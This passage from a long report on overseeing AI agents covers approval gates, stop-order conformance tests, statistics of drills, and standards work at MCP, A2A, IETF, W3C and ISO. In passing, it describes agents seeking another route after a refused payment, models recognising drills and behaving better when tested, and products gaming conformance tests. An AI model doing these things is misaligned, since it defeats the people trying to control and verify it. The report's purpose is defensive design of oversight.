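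| Spending limits | Allow charges under €50 | An agent splits a large charge, or does harm that costs nothing |
| Automated reviewers | Have a second model check each request | The reviewer misses the same mistakes as the agent |
| Refusal on timeout | Treat silence as a no | The traveller loses the room because the manager was busy |

Risk tiers and spending limits remove the most requests. If 180 of the 240 hourly requests are for holds that the agent can release alone and 48 are for charges under €50, only 12 an hour remain. The spending limit needs a running total, as a grant does. Sorting actions into tiers is error-prone. Yan built a classifier that read tools' descriptions and tested it with rules that blocked whole categories of action. It failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

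Batching may make people read more carefully. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. However, people may reject a plan simply to improve it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A batch should let the manager remove one booking without rejecting the others.

Sampling is more useful for measuring how often agents make mistakes than for preventing them. If the manager checks 5% of the 228 actions an hour that no longer need approval, and 1% of those actions are wrong, a mistake turns up in the sample about once every nine hours.

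An automated reviewer's value depends on what happens after it objects. In Yan's experiment, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions and passed them to people, who approved 46% of them. If the model had refused everything it flagged, it would have blocked all seven, along with three actions the user had requested. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to refuse clear breaches of a limit itself and send only unclear cases to a person.

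Refusing a payment when the approval request times out is the right default, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. A rejected action must never take effect, so the gate has to recognise the same payment when the agent tries it through a different tool.

### Whether real-time oversight is practical

Critics argue that people can't meaningfully oversee groups of agents that work for hours or days. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to their speed, their number and the way sub-agents interact, and adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on them. Oversight also costs money and removes some of the autonomy that makes the agents useful. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) attributes to NIST the view that meaningful real-time oversight of long-running autonomous processes is practically impossible.

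People also get worse at stepping in as they do less of the work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites research showing that more automation improves routine performance but leaves operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) accepts that nobody can give step-by-step commands to an agent that never stops running. It proposes treating human attention as a scarce resource, with rules for when an agent must pause and ask, and automated supervisors to help. The paper acknowledges that this raises the further problem of how a less capable supervisor can oversee a more capable system.

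Approval gates also help, because people don't have to keep up with the agents if actions take effect only after a person approves them. A minute of the manager's time also costs little compared with an unwanted non-refundable room.

This reply works for effects that are few and can wait. It doesn't cover harm that builds up over many small actions, such as collusion on prices. The critics are right that people can't approve every action, but they haven't shown that people can't decide on the few effects that matter most. A standard should require human decisions for those, let software enforce the limits on everything else, and have people review patterns across agents at set times. It shouldn't let a company claim that someone is watching every action.

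### Missing measures for groups of agents

Nobody yet knows how many agents one person can oversee well. Nannini and colleagues found no published, validated measures of how well people oversee multi-agent systems. Testers would therefore have no established way to verify that a system meets a standard for the human oversight the EU AI Act requires.

Existing studies cover much simpler work than that of a travel manager overseeing 40 agents from several companies. Yan's participants supervised one simulated agent for a few minutes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them from one company, who gave their agents fairly small tasks. Parts of the travel manager's job may also have nothing to do with the screen. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real oversight task for three months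 and concluded that interface design can support some characteristics of the work but not others.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, how much mental effort it takes and whether the system recovers. For the travel manager, that means counting the wrong charges caught, the valid ones refused and the travellers who still got a room, because the presence of an approval button doesn't show any of these results.

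Companies also lack the records needed to calculate these figures. Nannini and colleagues report that current governance products don't record who had authority over a particular action and how that person used it. A standard could require companies to log each request as the overseer saw it, along with the overseer's answer, the time taken and the outcome, and to publish the totals. The pass mark could be set later, once the totals show what overseers can achieve.

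## Testing whether a product conforms

Logs of approvals show how overseers perform once agents are at work. Before signing a contract, a travel company also wants to know whether the hotel company's product stops when told to. It can partly find out by using a conformance test, a repeatable check that a product does what a standard requires.

### From a requirement to a test

Nobody can test the requirement "the agent shall stop promptly", because it doesn't specify what the agent is doing when the test begins or what counts as stopping. A testable requirement has four parts: a starting state, a trigger, an observation point for the result, and a pass rule. The table shows these parts for three of the trip's requirements.

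| | No payment after a rejection | The flight survives a hotel cancellation | Every agent reports that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required state | The hotel agent has asked to charge €590, and a parallel step could make the same charge | The flight is booked, the room is on hold, and both agents use the same currency agent | Five agents are working, and the tester has secretly disconnected the room-search agent |
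| Trigger | The travel manager rejects the charge | The traveller cancels the hotel | The manager orders "stop all" |
| Observation point | A test payment company's log | The same log and both reservation systems | The stop report, the tester's own list of agents and the payment log |
| Pass rule | No charge for the room by any route | Flight unchanged, hold released, no hotel charge | Four agents *stopped*, one *unknown*, and no later effect from the four |

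All three observation points are outside the product, so the hotel agent can't pass by describing its own behaviour favourably. The third test includes a broken agent to catch a product that reports five agents as stopped without confirming it.

The first test should run until the payment company has accounted for every request or the grant has expired, because a charge can wait in a queue for an hour. A product that never pays for anything would pass this test, so the tester should also do a second run in which the manager approves. That run should produce exactly one charge.

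Timing also matters in the second test. The hotel booking can be at any of four stages (before the hold, on hold, charge sent, paid but unconfirmed), and the flight can be paid or unpaid, so the test has eight runs. The pass rule for the hotel changes after payment, when the product must report the charge and the result of any refund request.

Khan defined what counted as a violation before running each framework test, which prevented awkward results from being reinterpreted afterwards. A standard's pass rules should likewise be published before anyone submits a product.

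### Messages, software and models

Some tests check only the format of messages, such as whether a cancellation names the right task and gets a valid reply. Others check the software around the model, including the gate and the register of delegated work. In these tests, the tester replaces the model with a script that always requests the same actions. Given the same starting state and order of events, the software should do the same thing every time. Khan's framework tests used this method, and each verdict was the same in at least three separate environments.

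Tests of the model itself give a success rate rather than a single pass or fail. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random and can react to small changes in the prompt, so the same stop order may succeed nine times and fail the tenth. The rate applies only to the situations tested.

Even software tests need care with timing. *Conformance evidence* (2026), the test record of an MCP library written in Elixir, describes an earlier version that failed 2 of 80 checks in a full run, although the two scenarios involved passed when run alone. The server had started sending requests before its connection was ready. After a fix, ten full runs in a row passed. Stop tests involve parallel work and are especially prone to such timing faults, so a tester should force each possible order of events instead of waiting for it to happen.

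Drafters should prefer repeatable tests when they have a choice. For example, a gate must block a rejected payment whatever the model does, so testers can check that requirement without running a model.

### MCP's rule for final proposals

MCP's maintainers change the protocol through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Under Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs*, a proposal that changes behaviour another program can observe becomes final only when:

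1. The project's conformance suite includes a scenario for it.
2. A traceability file links every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT to a check, or gives a reason for leaving it out.
3. The scenario passes on the proposal's reference implementation, a working example of the feature.

The 28 July 2026 release was the first under this rule, according to Carleton (2026), an Anthropic engineer who leads MCP's conformance testing. The reasoning is that a reference implementation shows only one way to build a feature, and developers using other programming languages still have to interpret the English text. Writing the test can also expose an ambiguity while it is easy to fix.

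Anyone may write the test scenario. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* make the proposal's sponsor responsible for confirming that the file is complete, and the suite's maintainers review the test code. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes precedence. Failing a SHOULD requirement produces only a warning.

A safety standard should include the same kind of traceability file, so that buyers can see which requirements are untested. If a proposal has ten MUST requirements and eight of them are excluded from testing, it is either hard to test or unfinished.

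### What the suite covers on cancellation and consent

mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, an independent library's copy of MCP's official list, shows that in mid-2026 the suite excluded all four entries on cancelling a request under the proposal that removed the opening handshake. Over HTTP, a client cancels by closing the response stream, so the tester has no channel for seeing whether the server stopped. For programs on the same machine, the necessary test harness didn't exist yet. A draft of the MCP specification also uses only SHOULD for stopping cancelled work, so a failed check would produce only a warning.

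The HTTP exclusion results from watching only messages. A safety test could have the server offer a dummy payment tool that writes to a log, then close the stream and check whether a charge appears in the log.

Consent has better coverage, with checks for 17 of the 33 requirements in the proposal on questions to the user. For example, one check tests whether a server rejects an altered approval token. But the suite doesn't check that a single-use token works only once, because the tester can't tell which servers that requirement applies to. A payment server could therefore accept one approval twice and still pass. No check establishes that a person saw the question, because what a client displays counts as unobservable under the rule.

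Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* uses the suite to rank the project's development kits. Kits in the top tier must pass every applicable required test, those in the second must pass 80%, and the third has no minimum. No tier requires the Tasks extension, which contains the command to cancel long-running work. In August 2026, the Elixir library passed all 37 scored scenarios but failed nine unscored ones, all about Tasks, which the library had switched off. A buyer therefore couldn't learn from its score whether it can cancel a slow payment.

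An 80% pass mark would be a poor choice for stop tests because a product could pass while failing the tests that protect the traveller's money. Combined scores can also hide poor results in one role. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that the PHP kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. A standard should require separate results for each role and a pass on every stop test in that role.

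### A2A's test kits

A2A has a Technology Compatibility Kit that separates mandatory tests from optional ones and uses the agent's card to decide which to run. An agent that declares fewer features therefore faces fewer tests. One published version of the kit covers A2A 0.3.0, so a standard has to cite the version of the kit that matches the protocol version it uses.

A2A's *ITK* (2026), an integration test kit, sends one nested instruction through a chain of agents to check that different A2A development kits work together. The A2A project describes the kit's purpose as verifying that messages get through. A tester could also use the chain to test stopping, by cancelling the task at the first agent and checking whether the last one stops.

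### What 300 clean drills prove

Suppose a model receives 300 stop orders and obeys all of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 drills without a failure, so after 300 clean drills the tester can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* clean drills, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean drills, while a single failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6%. At a 1% failure rate, a travel company that issues 1,000 stop orders a month would see about ten ignored.

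The drills are rarely independent, though. A tester might write 30 bookings and run each ten times on the same model version. If the model misreads a particular wording once, it will probably misread it again, and the same goes for successes. Statisticians often approximate the effective number of drills as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs of each booking and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 drills are worth about 55, and the limit rises to roughly 5%. If repeated runs always agree, they are worth only 30, and the limit is about 9.5%. More bookings improve the estimate faster than more repeats.

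Even 300 different bookings can miss a flaw, such as one that appears only in German when every booking is in English. They also test only one version of the model. An update may remove a flaw or introduce another, so the tester can't combine the results of drills on the old and new versions. Thirty clean drills after an update again give a limit of 9.5%, however many the previous version passed. A hotel company that rents its model from a supplier therefore needs notice of every update. Its software tests remain valid if the software and its settings haven't changed, which is another reason to put the most important requirements in the software.

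### Four conformance levels

An older description of A2A's kit mentions four compliance tiers meant to help companies decide what to deploy. A safety standard could also have four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the company shows | When the result lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declared | A signed list of the stop commands it supports, its deadlines and its stop contact | The product changes |
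| 2. Messages | A pass on every message test for its role | The protocol version or the software changes |
| 3. Effects | A pass on tests like the three above, with a scripted model; published failure rates for the real model | The software changes; for the rates, the model changes |
| 4. Chain | A successful stop drill with at least two other companies | Any participant's product changes, or after a year |

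In a Level 4 drill, the companies would book the trip with test accounts while the payment company secretly delays one charge. The travel manager then orders a stop. The hotel company passes if it reports *unknown* until the payment company accounts for the charge.

Each level applies to one product in one role. If the hotel agent has reached Level 3 but its payment tool has reached only Level 1, the travel company shouldn't advertise a Level 3 booking. Level 2 results will need regular renewal because Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules a new specification for every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027.

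### Objections to testing

Developers may build their products to pass the test. That is the aim of testing message formats, but a product could also recognise the test payment company's address and hold only the charges sent there. Testers can make this harder by changing names and amounts, timing the stop at random and inspecting the settings of the live gate. For model drills, they need some tests that developers haven't seen. Developers can't easily dispute a secret test, so the tester should publish each set after using it and write a new one.

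A model may also recognise a drill and behave better than usual. Using recordings of real work helps, since those in Biyani and colleagues' shutdown tests looked less artificial than the benchmarks did. A company can also run occasional drills through its live system, using refundable rooms, and compare the results with those of genuine stop orders. Neither method proves that the model failed to recognise the drill. Tests with a scripted model avoid this problem because the gate's software contains no model that could recognise a drill.

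The harder objection is that a certificate may make buyers less careful without making the product safer. Some current results would be easy to misread. For example, the web framework Plain keeps a list of MCP tests that it expects to fail, including at least twelve on questions to the user, and its test command still reports success if only those fail. The list is public and explains each gap, but a buyer who sees the success report may not open it. A certificate should therefore list its exclusions beside the level, for example "payments outside the gate: not tested". Some buyers will still ignore them, so the standard's maintainers should also compare incidents across levels and withdraw any level that makes no difference.

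Testing is less of a burden at the lower levels. The Elixir library's second run, with 33 scenarios, finished two seconds after its first. UltraSkye says its independent checker, *a2a-compliance*, gives operators a graded verdict on any A2A address in seconds. In the September talk, Carleton was also due to introduce hosted tests for products already in use. Level 3 requires a test copy of the product and repeated model drills, and Level 4 takes staff time at several companies. A standard could limit those two levels to products that can cause effects, so that a small developer whose agent only searches for rooms would not have to test beyond Level 2.

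### Who should run the tests

Self-declaration is the cheapest method and can keep up with frequent updates, but the company chooses what to report. *Conformance evidence* is a good model for it. The file includes a disclaimer that it isn't a certification, and it lists the exact versions, the commands and a fingerprint of the code so that anyone can repeat the run. Self-declaration of this kind is probably enough for Levels 1 and 2.

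Third-party certification suits Level 3 because an independent laboratory can inspect the gate and keep some drills secret. Certification is slower and costs more, however, and the laboratory usually depends on fees from the companies it examines. A certificate for a model could also be out of date by the time the laboratory issues it, so the laboratory should certify the software and the company should publish new model rates after each update. MCP's tiers combine the two approaches. Maintainers run the tests themselves, and a working group assigns the tier and may demote a kit whose tests fail continuously for four weeks.

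A public interoperability event brings together products from several companies, as Level 4 requires. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event* (2026) sets out the rules for one planned for 7 to 9 December. Participants test one another's products and record each feature as working, failed or impossible to test, and the organiser publishes the results. A feature gets a tick if it worked with at least one partner, though the results also show the number of partners. A participant needs only one tick to count as successful.

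The OpenID Foundation's event covers logins and permissions, and the Foundation accepts only results on which the partners agree. An event for testing stop orders would need its own tests and a different rule for disagreements. For example, after a stop order, the hotel company might report that its agent had stopped while the payment company's log showed a new charge. The organiser should publish that disagreement and count it as a failure until the companies can explain it.

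## Taking the work to open-source and internet standards bodies

Before several companies can run a joint stop drill, they need a specification to build from and an organisation to maintain it. Suppose someone has drafted a short specification that requires any company receiving a stop order to reply with a stop report, giving its status as *stopped*, *still running* or *unknown* and listing the changes it has already made. The Agentic AI Foundation, the IETF and the W3C could each take on this specification, but their rules differ.

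| | Agentic AI Foundation | IETF | W3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can propose work | Anyone, though an MCP proposal needs a maintainer as its sponsor | Anyone, by posting a draft | Anyone, in a community group; mainly W3C members, in a working group |
| Who decides | Each project's own technical leaders | The working group, by rough consensus, and then the IETF's steering group | The working group, by consensus, after review by W3C's members |
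| Patents | Contributors license the patents that their own contributions need | Participants disclose patents they know about, but may charge for them | Working group participants license essential patents free of charge, with limited exceptions |
| How the result spreads | Through the official development kits | Developers choose to build it | Browser makers and web developers choose to build it |

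The patent rules matter because a licence fee would give small companies a reason to leave the stop report out. According to the IETF slides from Vienna, participants who know that they, their employer or their sponsor controls a patent on a contribution must disclose it or stay out of the discussion. The owner can still charge for a licence, but a working group that knows about the patent can choose another design. The Apache 2.0 licence, which A2A uses and MCP has adopted for new contributions, includes a free patent licence that covers only what each contributor added. No standards body's rules bind a patent owner who never took part.

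### MCP and A2A under one foundation

The Linux Foundation launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 with three projects: MCP, Block's agent goose, and OpenAI's AGENTS.md format for instructions to coding agents. Its top-tier founding members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members pay fees, and a governing board sets the budget and decides which projects to admit. Each project makes its own technical decisions, so a company can't get the stop report into MCP just by joining the foundation.

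A2A moved into the foundation on 17 August 2026. A drafter would still have to make a separate proposal for each protocol, but the two projects may come to share a vocabulary. According to the IETF minutes, Sam Betts told the Vienna meeting that the foundation was working on a taxonomy and hoped the IETF group would adopt its terms. Getting "overseer" into that taxonomy would be a small but useful first step, because later documents have to name the role before they can give it powers.

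To get the stop report into MCP, the drafter would probably go through these steps:

1. Build it as an extension and show it working in a development kit.
2. Write an enhancement proposal and find a maintainer to sponsor it.
3. Add a scenario to the conformance suite, which MCP requires before a proposal of this kind can become final.
4. Win the approval of the core maintainers, the small group that rules on proposals.

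The result would be an optional extension, like Tasks. The maintainers could make it mandatory by moving it into the core specification as a MUST. Every product that claims to conform would then need it, even a server that only looks up the weather. A rule limited to tools that can cause effects would probably meet less resistance. A weaker option is to require the extension in top-tier development kits. Developers would then have the code but would still have to switch it on.

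A caller can't make an extension compulsory in A2A, so the pressure to adopt one would have to come from buyers. If a few large travel companies refused to buy from hotel agents without the stop report, anyone selling hotel rooms through agents would in practice have to provide it, whether or not either protocol's maintainers agreed.

### The votes in Vienna

The IETF has no members. People take part as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time. The chairs of a working group look for rough consensus, which means the group has considered every objection, even if it hasn't satisfied every objector. A new working group often begins with a "birds of a feather" session, where people discuss whether a problem justifies forming one. The steering group then approves or rejects a charter, which limits what the working group may do.

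The agent communication proposal, agentproto, developed through side meetings in Madrid and Montreal and a session in Shenzhen in March 2026. For the Shenzhen session, *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) listed four areas of work: calling services, sessions, keeping a human in the loop, and access tokens with tight limits.

The IETF attendance list for the Vienna session on 23 July has 368 names. The chairs took non-binding shows of hands on eight questions.

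| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should a group form, based on this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
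| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

About three in four of those who took a side wanted a group, and about three in four rejected its scope. The second result doesn't show whether people wanted the group to do more or less. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete", and speakers had complained in both directions. (A co-chair compiled the draft minutes with an AI model, so the speakers' names are provisional.)

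The last question, about implementing the result, matters most for adoption. Forty-two people offered to implement it, less than a third of the number who offered to write or review drafts. That may understate the interest, because the chairs added the question during the session and only 110 people answered it. Forty-two implementers could also be enough if they worked on widely used products, but the show of hands didn't record what they worked on.

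### What the draft charter left out

The draft charter excluded "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding the subject altogether. Bisht didn't expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect misuse. The stop report is such a signal, because it describes what an agent has done without prescribing how it should reason.

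Pamela Dingle wanted the charter discussion to cover revocation. Naveed Ihsanullah wanted an agent's owner to remain identifiable after the agent's credentials expire. He asked whether the planned gap analysis would list this "durable ownership" as a gap or treat it as already covered by another group, such as OAuth or WIMSE. Thomas Hardjono asked whether ownership could be defined in a way that assigns legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

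Human approval also has a weaker position than in March, when it was one of four headline areas. The July charter mentions it mainly under the "framework", a document describing how the protocols fit together. Stephen Farrell suggested dropping the framework, Arnaud Taddei also opposed the framework, and Brian Trammell wanted to keep it only as a reference for terms. If the group follows any of them, the approval requirement may disappear unless someone moves it into the session protocol.

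Even with a better charter, agentproto could cover only part of stopping an agent. In the trip example, agentproto would handle ending the hotel agent's session, the OAuth group would handle withdrawing the agent's grant, and WIMSE would handle identifying the agent. Each group decides on changes to its own protocols, so a drafter should bring the same example to all three.

In the discussion, Parisa Foroughi pointed out that A2A already has a context ID for agents working towards the same objective, and Trammell replied that the IETF could define what such an ID means across protocols. The flight and hotel bookings, which now lack a shared ID, could then have one, and an overseer investigating the trip could find both.

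### How the discovery group got its charter

A separate proposal, DAWN, concerned how one agent finds another. Its session, held two days before agentproto's, went worse in some respects. In the minutes from IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla asked whether the IETF should do anything at all, and Jonathan Rosenberg called discovery across the whole internet unsolvable. M. Usama Sardar argued that leaving out trust made little sense if some of the agents found might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, feared that the proponents were trying to "boil the ocean" and was unsure whether a charter would follow.

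But he gave them a timetable. If the charter was ready for discussion in September, the steering group could consider it in October and the working group could start at the November meeting in San Francisco. In APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026), one attendee judged that there was enough support to continue.

By 25 August, the proponents had renamed "Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities" to "Discovery of Agents With Names". That day's version of IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) was still a proposal. The 22 October version is approved, and the IETF lists the working group as active, so DAWN had its charter in time for the San Francisco meeting.

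The approved charter covers discovery only within a local network, within an organisation, and between parties that already trust each other. A travel agent could use the result to find a partner company's hotel agent, but not to search the internet for anyone selling rooms in Vienna. The charter excludes ranking agents, managing their identities and evaluating trust, so DAWN won't settle durable ownership either, although Ihsanullah had also asked its proponents about accountability.

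DAWN will define the minimum public information about an agent, such as its type, how to reach it and which protocol it uses. A drafter could ask the group to include the address for stop orders, which is arguably information about how to reach the agent. The charter also requires the group to protect the integrity of what it publishes, which would make it harder for an impostor to substitute a different address.

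Agentproto's position is less certain. In early July, the IETF page listed the proposal as "Not chartered yet". The meeting's next steps were a new mailing list and a revised scope, and according to the minutes, someone from the MCP project had already suggested changes to the charter. DAWN's approved charter names Agentproto as a group to coordinate with, but that doesn't show that the steering group has approved Agentproto. A drafter should check its status before planning around it, and DAWN's example suggests that a smaller scope would improve its chances of approval.

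### W3C's community groups

The W3C's AI Agent Protocol Community Group is easier to join because participants don't have to pay for W3C membership. It has produced a document of use cases and has been working on a draft specification. Any five people can also start a new community group.

In October 2025, the group compared three ways to find an agent. Chang (2025), who circulates its meeting summaries, lists them as a central MCP registry, the domain name system (DNS), and a file at a standard location on a company's website. The group leaned towards the file. DAWN will consider DNS, but DNS and the file could work together. Many of the IETF's DNS specialists want DNS to hold only basic contact information, according to APNIC. A file on the website could hold the rest.

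The next meeting, in November, was about trust. Chang reports that members discussed how to check the software making a request and whether OpenID Federation, a way for organisations to vouch for one another, could support A2A. In December, Chang writes, one member called mutual authentication essential to protect agents from an attacker who intercepts their messages and poses as each to the other. Such an attacker could block the travel manager's stop order and reply *stopped* while the hotel agent carried on. The group left changes to its draft open for review until early January 2026.

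The related Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has a scope closer to a safety interface. Its draft charter covers identity, delegation, logs and definitions of conformance.

Anything these groups publish will be a Community Group Report, which is not a W3C standard. A standard, called a W3C Recommendation, has to come from a working group chartered by W3C. That group must respond to outside comments, including reviews of accessibility, privacy, security and use in different languages. It must also show that developers can implement the text, and W3C's members review the result before publication. A Community Group Report can skip all of these steps. Its patent protection is also weaker, because contributors license only what they contributed unless they sign a further agreement covering the final text.

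A report still gives developers something to try, and a working group may later adopt it as a starting point. But advertising a product as having "W3C-compliant stop controls" based only on a report would mislead buyers. The W3C may be a better place to take approval requests than stop orders, because it has experience with accessibility and agentproto's draft charter excludes user interface design.

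### Standardise now or wait

Proponents of early standards mainly cite fragmentation. Ciavaglia made this case in Vienna with Yao Kehan of China Mobile and Lionel Morand of Huawei. Suhas Nandakumar, speaking as an implementer, said that dozens of agent frameworks have their own ways of sending messages, and that the custom code between them grows with the square of their number. Connecting 24 frameworks directly to one another would take 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 connections, whereas with a common protocol each framework would need only one. Nandakumar also saw security gaps in the existing mix of frameworks and custom code, and Cullen Jennings of Cisco wanted the IETF involved because it is rigorous about security and privacy.

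Safety features are also harder to add later. A company can send a reliable stop report only if it has kept a register of the work it delegated, and that register is easier to build before the company has thousands of customers. MCP, for example, lost its task list because many existing servers couldn't tell their callers apart.

On the other side, Farrell worried that the authorisation information passed between agents was very complicated and that nobody had shown how to handle it safely. He wanted the IETF to wait for a proof of concept and then fill the gaps. Grace Rachmany suggested that what others called fragmentation might be early experimentation. She also raised the problem of lock-in, asking how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Richard Barnes thought managing sessions looked like a job for applications. Participants noted that none of the internet's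 established protocols for web pages, email or remote login can pause and resume.

Five days after the meeting, just as the IETF's proponents were calling for a session layer, a version of MCP came out without protocol-level sessions. This could mean that agents can do without sessions or, as Rosenberg concluded, that MCP's difficulties with them show the need for a new protocol. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild their products on an IETF layer. Dan Druta wanted the charter to reassure companies that they wouldn't have to "rip and replace" what they had. Retrofitting is already expensive and waiting will make it more so, but if the standard is badly chosen, companies would have to pay for retrofitting twice.

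Farrell's demand for a proof of concept is reasonable, and a drafter can apply it to each part of the stop report separately. Khan's gate is working code that blocks a rejected payment inside one company. The only evidence for confirming a stop across several companies is Zhu and Wang's small test, which used no real outside services. A standards body could therefore agree on the three possible replies and the format of the effects list now, while companies experiment with ways to confirm that *stopped* is true. Publishing the format first as an extension, with its own version number, would reduce the risk of lock-in because its maintainers could revise it without waiting for a new release of MCP or A2A.

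This would not answer Farrell's other doubt, about whether the world would pay attention. FIPA's careful specifications were also used mainly in research. The stop report needs at least two companies ready to use it, preferably a buyer and a seller, before its author spends years in a working group.

### Who takes part, and what they want

Large vendors gain from common protocols because their agents can reach more customers. A stop report benefits them less directly. The hotel company has to build it, but the travel company gets the evidence and might use it to demand a refund. Work on connecting agents is likely to attract more engineers than work on stopping them, unless buyers insist. Companies that both sell agents and rely on other companies' agents would have to build stop reports but would also receive the evidence, so a drafter should look to them for support first.

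The presenters in Vienna worked for Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Alibaba and Cisco, all of which sell network equipment, connections or cloud services. That may help explain why they concentrated on sessions, video streams and recovery from lost connections. It doesn't make their proposal wrong, and the "cancel the hotel" example came from them. None of them worked for Anthropic, which created MCP, or Google, which created A2A. Krishnan expected people who take part in both the standards body and the open-source projects to coordinate the work, which depends on those people having the time.

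Time is also the main obstacle for safety researchers and users. Nobody needs to travel to take part, and 672 people joined the July IETF meeting online, compared with 1,230 on site, by APNIC's count. But following a working group for several years is much easier for someone whose employer sells the technology than for a university researcher or a travel manager. The attendance list gives affiliations but not expertise, so it is unclear how many safety specialists came. The draft charter excluded agent behaviour, which gave them little reason to attend.

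In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, which advises the IETF, published a statement that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. Users can appeal to this principle, but it doesn't give them a vote. It also fits overseers imperfectly, since a travel manager, for example, may want to stop something the traveller wants to continue.

The use-case document may be the easiest way for both groups to contribute. Agentproto's draft charter calls for use cases to check whether existing protocols are suitable, and writing one requires more knowledge of the work than of network engineering. A travel manager and a safety researcher could describe a hotel payment that goes through after a stop order, list what the manager needed to know at each point, and ask Agentproto to show which message would have carried that information.

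## Taking the work to formal and governmental standards bodies

The Agentic AI Foundation, the IETF and the W3C could publish a specification for the stop report, but they couldn't require a hotel company to send such reports. Most formal standards bodies can't either, but their standards gain force when a law, a public contract or a trade rule refers to them. The table shows which parts of a safety interface each body could take on.

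| Body | Work that bears on agents | What it could take | Time | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Controllability, human oversight, logging | The meaning of each stop command; the action record | 18 to 36 months | Voluntary |
| ITU-T | Agent interoperability, trust and identity | The stop contact and the agent's identity | Nine months for one recent text | Voluntary |
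| IEEE | Fail-safe design, transparency | Safe states | About seven years for its fail-safe standard | Voluntary |
| ETSI | AI security | Protecting stop controls from attack | Varies | Voluntary, unless the European Commission cites the text |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Human oversight under the EU AI Act | Stop requirements for high-risk systems | More than three years so far | Presumption of conformity once cited |
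| NIST | Agent security and identity | Guidance that buyers can copy into contracts | No fixed schedule | Voluntary, except where US rules require it |

### Controllability and oversight at ISO and IEC

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which set up the subcommittee SC 42 for AI in 2017. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee has an American chair, and ANSI, the US national standards body, runs its secretariat. ISO expects SC 42 to advise other committees that work on AI applications, so a definition of "stop" agreed in SC 42 could spread to standards for vehicles or medical devices.

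SC 42's closest text is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on controllability published in 2024. It covers how a controller observes a system's state, moves it to another state and takes over control, including the time and resources a takeover requires and how to test it. This fits the travel manager who has to take over a booking ten minutes before the room hold lapses. But the controller must be able to observe the system, and the travel company can't observe the hotel agent.

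A companion document, ISO/IEC 42105, extends TS 8200 and covers human oversight throughout a system's life. It reached a committee ballot in December 2024, according to an ISO/IEC (2024) listing. Its stated scope is guidance rather than requirements, so a tester couldn't fail a product for ignoring it. It could still be a good place for the model approval request, as an example for companies to copy. The action record would fit better in SC 42's logging standard, which sets requirements for recording events in AI systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024).

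There is little sign that JTC 1 has made software agents a priority. At a January workshop, it said "physical AI", such as robots, needed standards immediately, according to its newsletter (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The main outcomes listed from its May plenary include work on the metaverse and 3D printing but no agent project (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). ISO (2026) lists no new SC 42 project for August, though one month's list is weak evidence. It does list a proposed "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness" from ISO's blockchain committee, with voting due to end on 30 October. A drafter should find out whether "agent" there means an AI agent, since a second ISO definition of the word would be hard to remove later.

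A proposal to SC 42 usually comes from a national body or one of SC 42's own working groups. It goes to a twelve-week ballot, where it needs two-thirds of the votes cast and at least five countries willing to supply experts. Work then follows a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. A stop standard accepted in January 2027 on the longest track could come out in January 2030. On MCP's current schedule, six new versions of the protocol would be released in that time. Dates also slip. In October 2024, SC 42 resolved to delay one taxonomy standard by nine months, to April 2027.

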